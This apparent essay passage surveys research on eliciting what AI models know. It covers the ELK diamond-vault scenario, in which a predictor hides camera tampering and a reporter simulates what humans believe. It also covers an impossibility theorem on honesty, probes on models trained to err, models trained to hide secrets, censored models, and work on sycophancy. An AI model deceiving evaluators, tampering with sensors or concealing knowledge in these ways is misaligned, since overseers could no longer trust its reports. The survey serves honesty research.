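The idea is also less new than the word "novel" suggests. Cancer researchers have used fragment length for years, and Goodfire chose its statistics partly because of their work. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review that predates Goodfire's report, already discusses fragment patterns in diseases of the ageing brain. In chess, researchers tested AlphaZero's ideas for novelty by comparing them with human games. The closest equivalent here is a literature search, which suggests that Pleiades helped researchers choose among known kinds of signal. Goodfire similarly describes the contribution as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. In its marketing, however, on its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

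No independent group appears to have confirmed the marker as of December 2026. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* says experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. The trade publication GEN repeats the claim without an outside check, and reports that 15 UK sites are using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX. That study could show whether the full model is useful to doctors, but it would not test the 11-number marker unless the researchers computed it separately.

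Even if fragment length were confirmed as a marker of Alzheimer's, it would be useful for diagnosis only if it added something to existing blood tests or worked in people for whom they fail. The United States now has four approved blood tests for the disease, up from none in early 2025, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). They measure proteins connected with the changes Alzheimer's causes in the brain.

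### Rules that are faithful to a wrong model

In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, a position paper that surveys the field, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution. They distinguish using what a model has learned, for instance by acting on its predictions, from extracting that knowledge in a form people can read and check. They know of no validated way to extract reliable knowledge in this form from models of structured data, such as tables, graphs and measurements over time. The successes they list are narrow. In one, researchers trained a network on the motions of the solar system and recovered the already known laws of orbital mechanics.

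Pleiades and ESM-2 read sequences, so they fall somewhat outside this claim. But Gao and colleagues' main warning, that a rule can correctly describe a model that is wrong about the world, applies to them too. Suppose a clinic had left its Alzheimer's patients' blood standing longer than the controls', and the delay changed the lengths of the fragments. A model would learn to use length. An autoencoder would correctly identify length as the reason for the model's predictions, and a simple detector based on length would work just as well on samples from that clinic. The mistake would show up only in blood that had been handled differently.

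Gao and colleagues therefore want researchers to test separately whether a rule matches the model, whether it matches the process that produced the data, and whether it still holds when someone intervenes in that process. For the Alzheimer's marker, the nine features are evidence that the rule matches the model, and data from the 25 people in OPTIMA are limited evidence that it matches the disease. Nobody has reported an intervention. A doctor could use a reliable marker without knowing why it works, but a company developing a drug from it would need to know whether the disease process itself produces the short fragments.

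They also warn that when researchers try many candidates, some will seem to work by chance. Goodfire's procedure started with 2,478 candidates and 81 people. The resampling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because every sample comes from the same 81 people. A stronger test would fix the 11 numbers and their weights in advance, then apply them to several hundred new patients and controls of the same age whose blood was handled the same way. Running the approved protein tests on the same samples would show whether fragment length adds anything to those tests.

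## Getting answers that the trainers cannot check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. The result was new, and people could confirm it without looking inside the model.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian is a table of slopes, like those the Jacobian lens averages, and its determinant is a single number computed from that table. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, one can always work out the input from the output.

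The counterexample turns three numbers into three others. The mathematician Terence Tao writes it out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog. For inputs a, b and c, the third output is

2a − 3a²b − a³c

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both make this zero. For the second, 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other two outputs also agree, so nobody could tell from the output which input had produced it. The rest of the check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, is a short calculation. Finding the map was much harder. A polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients to choose, while more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification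 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

The output alone showed that the model had contributed something new, without the concept vector or teaching experiment that researchers needed with AlphaZero. But many useful answers, such as whether a long program contains a security flaw, are as hard to check as to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a model for such tasks. Developers can break a task into parts that people can check, or they can train the model on easier tasks and hope that it also does well on the hard ones.

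### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain what could go wrong with that hope. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor receives the video so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

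Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and then make the camera show it still in place. A person would approve the plan because the predicted video would look fine. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict that video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

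The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator would look up where the diamond is and give the matching description. A human simulator instead takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

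| Case | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Training: someone tampers clumsily with the camera | Obvious signs of tampering | "No" | "No" |
| Later use: someone tampers undetectably | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. They differ only when people most need the truth. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake.

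Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would more naturally produce a translator than a human simulator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they look for a counterexample to every proposal. For instance, they consider extra cameras insufficient because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them.

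One proposal relied on pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator has to give the same answer in both. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers respond to what is actually happening. But a reporter could also vary its answers in response to some irrelevant difference in the predictor's internal state, and people could not tell which answer was right.

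The reporter in this example can already read the predictor's internals, so access to activations doesn't solve the problem by itself. Developers also need a way to favour a reporter that translates over one that simulates a person.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The reports do not record whether the sun was shining, although sunshine affects the measurements.

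A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to its value when making a decision, and latent otherwise. Rainfall is observable for both the AI and its developers, and sunshine is latent for both, but the AI may be much better than the developers at inferring sunshine from the measurements. The developers can make the AI's reward depend only on what they observe, not on the sunshine itself.

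An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. Write o for what the AI observes and P_A for the probabilities in its model. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong call after trusting a linesman who is right 99% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for an AI that is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to encourage honesty, as long as the people giving the rewards can recognise a true answer.

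The main step of the impossibility proof compares two goals that the AI might acquire:

- truth goal: score 1 for the answer that the evidence best supports, and 0 otherwise;
- evaluator goal: score 1 for the answer that the evaluator would give, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the evaluators assume that the sun shines whenever it doesn't rain, and this is true on every day in the training data. The answer "sunny" then scores 1 on every dry day under both goals. Later there is a dry day with thick fog, and the AI can infer the fog from the cold, still air. It should answer "not sunny" under the truth goal and "sunny" under the evaluator goal.

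More generally, the proof shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, an AI that pursues the evaluator goal gets a perfect score, so the feedback gives no reason to reject it. If the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside training, that AI will give the wrong answer there, although it could have given the right one. So even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest AI. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training is dishonest.

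The claim that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce honesty is broader than the formal theorem. The theorem covers strategies that, as far as the developers know, could produce any AI that performs optimally in training. Real training favours some solutions over others and might favour honest ones, but the theorem does not establish how likely that is. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, whereas Christiano and colleagues consider a mismatch between their descriptions a crucial part of the problem.

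The theorem does not rule out methods that read internals, because two AIs that give identical answers can compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability to provide feedback. But a probe trained on people's labels has the same ambiguity as the reporter. If the weather AI represents both "the sun is shining" and "the evaluators will think the sun is shining", the training labels fit either one. A linear probe narrows the choice because it can only find something that the model already represents in a simple form, but experiments are needed to determine whether it finds the truth.

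### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models that reproduce part of this ambiguity. They fine-tuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

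They then trained probes using only prompts with Alice. In these prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ in prompts with Bob.

In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Each task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the numbers in a sum. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, a probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

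So the probes mostly matched the right answer rather than the model's output. Probes in the middle layers did well, but those in later layers sometimes reproduced the model's wrong answers. The researchers chose an early layer using a rule that did not require any of Bob's questions, so the answers to those questions did not influence the choice.

Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did worse. It covered 54% of the distance when it learned from Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. That is discouraging, because its main attraction is that people can apply it directly to questions they cannot answer.

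Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when something was wrong, without recovering the answer. They recorded how the probes at all layers normally responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new response departed from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. People could use such an alarm to decide when to distrust an answer, but it would not give them a better one.

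Bob is a much simpler obstacle than a human simulator. His name marks every case in which the model will err, and his mistakes follow short rules that the model learned in a brief round of fine-tuning. A human simulator would draw on much of what people have written and would err only on questions that are hard for people. The best probe also did somewhat worse when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of adjustments, covering 69% of the distance rather than 76% for the same models.

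### Questions with more tempting wrong features

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported success with a method that uses no human labels. The method looks for true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. Later tests include features that compete more strongly with truth.

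Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions make such methods look better than they are. Using Llama models, they tested methods including probes trained without labels and probes trained on easy number comparisons. In one test, the prompt asked whether political claims were factually accurate, but most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

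In another test, the researchers trained on sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% were safe, because a developer who wants to detect malicious commands will probably have almost no examples of them. In a third test, they mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values. A good method should give confident verdicts on the solutions and uncertain ones on the values, which have no agreed answer.

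No method performed reliably well on any of these problems. Combining several probes, or mixing methods with and without labels, helped only partly. The researchers could see the failures because they had kept the correct answers for a final test. In real use, a probe that sorted claims by political leaning would still produce confident scores, and users could not detect the mistake from those scores.

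### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge that a model uses but denies having. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word without writing it. Another follows an instruction hidden in code in the prompt but won't reveal it. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues later used models like this third kind to test lie detectors.

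A smaller model, acting as an auditor, had to guess the secret. In ordinary conversations, it usually did better when it also received readings from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. The same kinds of readings barely helped when they came from the model before it learned the secret, so the useful information depended on the model having learned it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) gives an example of such a reading. The logit lens assigned the word "smile" a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 while a model gave hints about the word without ever writing it.

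The readings became less useful when the researchers asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations then. Methods that worked only through the model's text did better overall. For the gender and the coded instruction, these methods let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time.

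An earlier draft of the study also shows how artificial secrets can mislead. The training sets for the word and the gender were small and narrow, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Even so, a secret learned in one short round of training may be much easier to find than one that develops over long and varied training.

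*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using models that other people had trained to hide things. The Chinese Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they learned the facts. The researchers assembled 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

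Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could identify which of the models' answers were false. They did about as well as asking the censored model to judge its own answer, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. This is better evidence than the artificial secrets provide, because the researchers did not create the dishonesty. But they preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. If a model never answered truthfully, there would be much less evidence that it had the correct information. None of the methods for making the models more honest removed all the false answers.

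### Training with a description of the evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to get honest answers without reading activations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to the prompt in each training example, including flaws such as a tendency to accept whatever the user claims. The goal is for the model to associate flaws in the feedback with the described evaluator instead of learning them as general habits. After training, the developers describe a much better evaluator and hope that the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

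In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model treated the two sides of an issue evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels. Mismatched labels brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from the extra text alone. Before training on the slanted answers, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from the bad data.

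The other experiment tested sycophancy. A user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether it was correct. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, with a number s that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

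Averaged over nine training runs, the model now accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. In six of the runs, the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

The reward formula makes this test easier than it first appears, because honesty already earned more reward than agreement over about half of the range used in training. When s was 0.6, for example, the model earned 1 for correcting the user and only 0.6 for agreeing. The model had to extend this behaviour to an even stricter evaluator, but it did not have to learn honesty from feedback that always penalised it. The result of the first experiment is closer to the intended use, because every training answer there was slanted.

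The impossibility theorem still applies, because this method evaluates only what the model writes. A model could learn to write whatever a described evaluator would approve, which should be the truth if the evaluator is described as never wrong. But on questions beyond their own ability, the developers can't check how the model interprets that description. It might answer the way people imagine an infallible evaluator would.

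### The experimenters already know the answers

In all of these experiments, the researchers had the answers before they began. They knew which sums were right, which word they had made a model hide, and what had happened in Tiananmen Square. Mallen and colleagues accept this limitation because, they say, nobody could measure progress without correct answers. They left the answers to hard questions out of the probe's training data, then used them to score the probe.

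That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a probe that works on questions that are hard for a small model and easy for the researchers may fail on questions that are hard for everyone. Researchers also tend to try several layers, prompts and kinds of probe, and if they know the answers, they can discard whatever fails. Someone who needed the model's knowledge could not tell which ones had failed.

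Questions about the model's own beliefs are even harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so its false answer would be honest. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be deceiving them without intending to, as a stick insect deceives predators.

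Cooney and colleagues had the same difficulty with lie detectors. They suggest using only cases with strong evidence that the model holds the belief, such as when it acts on that belief in several harmless situations. They note that this may make the selection too cautious.

Facts about the world can be tested better if the answer becomes available later. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it within one degree of that position. Nobody could check the prediction when the astronomers made it, but they had committed to an answer that an observation could refute.

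Researchers could test a probe in the same way. They would fix the model, layer, probe and questions in advance, choosing questions that nobody can answer yet, such as what result a planned laboratory experiment will give. For each question, they would record the probe's reading, the model's written answer and the judgement of human experts. A probe that tracks what experts believe would agree with them even when they turned out to be wrong, so the informative questions are those on which the probe and the experts disagree.

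Suppose there were 200 questions and the two disagreed on 40 of them. If experiments later showed that the probe was right on 30 of the 40, guessing would do that well only about once in 900 attempts. Comparing the probe with the model's written answers in the same way would show whether reading the activations had added anything to asking the model. The researchers would also need questions that the model has no way of answering, to see whether the probe's confidence drops on them.

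Open problems in mathematics could supply some of the questions. For example, before July 2026, researchers could have tested whether a model represented the Jacobian conjecture as false. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote about the conjecture. Models now settle such problems often enough for researchers to collect a useful number of them, provided they record the readings before anyone finds a proof.

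Such a test would still cover only questions that somebody eventually answers. A probe could pass it and still fail on a question like the one about the diamond, where the system's own actions determine what people can later observe. Researchers could imitate that case by letting a model control some of the evidence evaluators see, while keeping an independent record of what really happened that neither the model nor the evaluators can access. The people who build the probe would also have to work without that record until they had committed to their readings.
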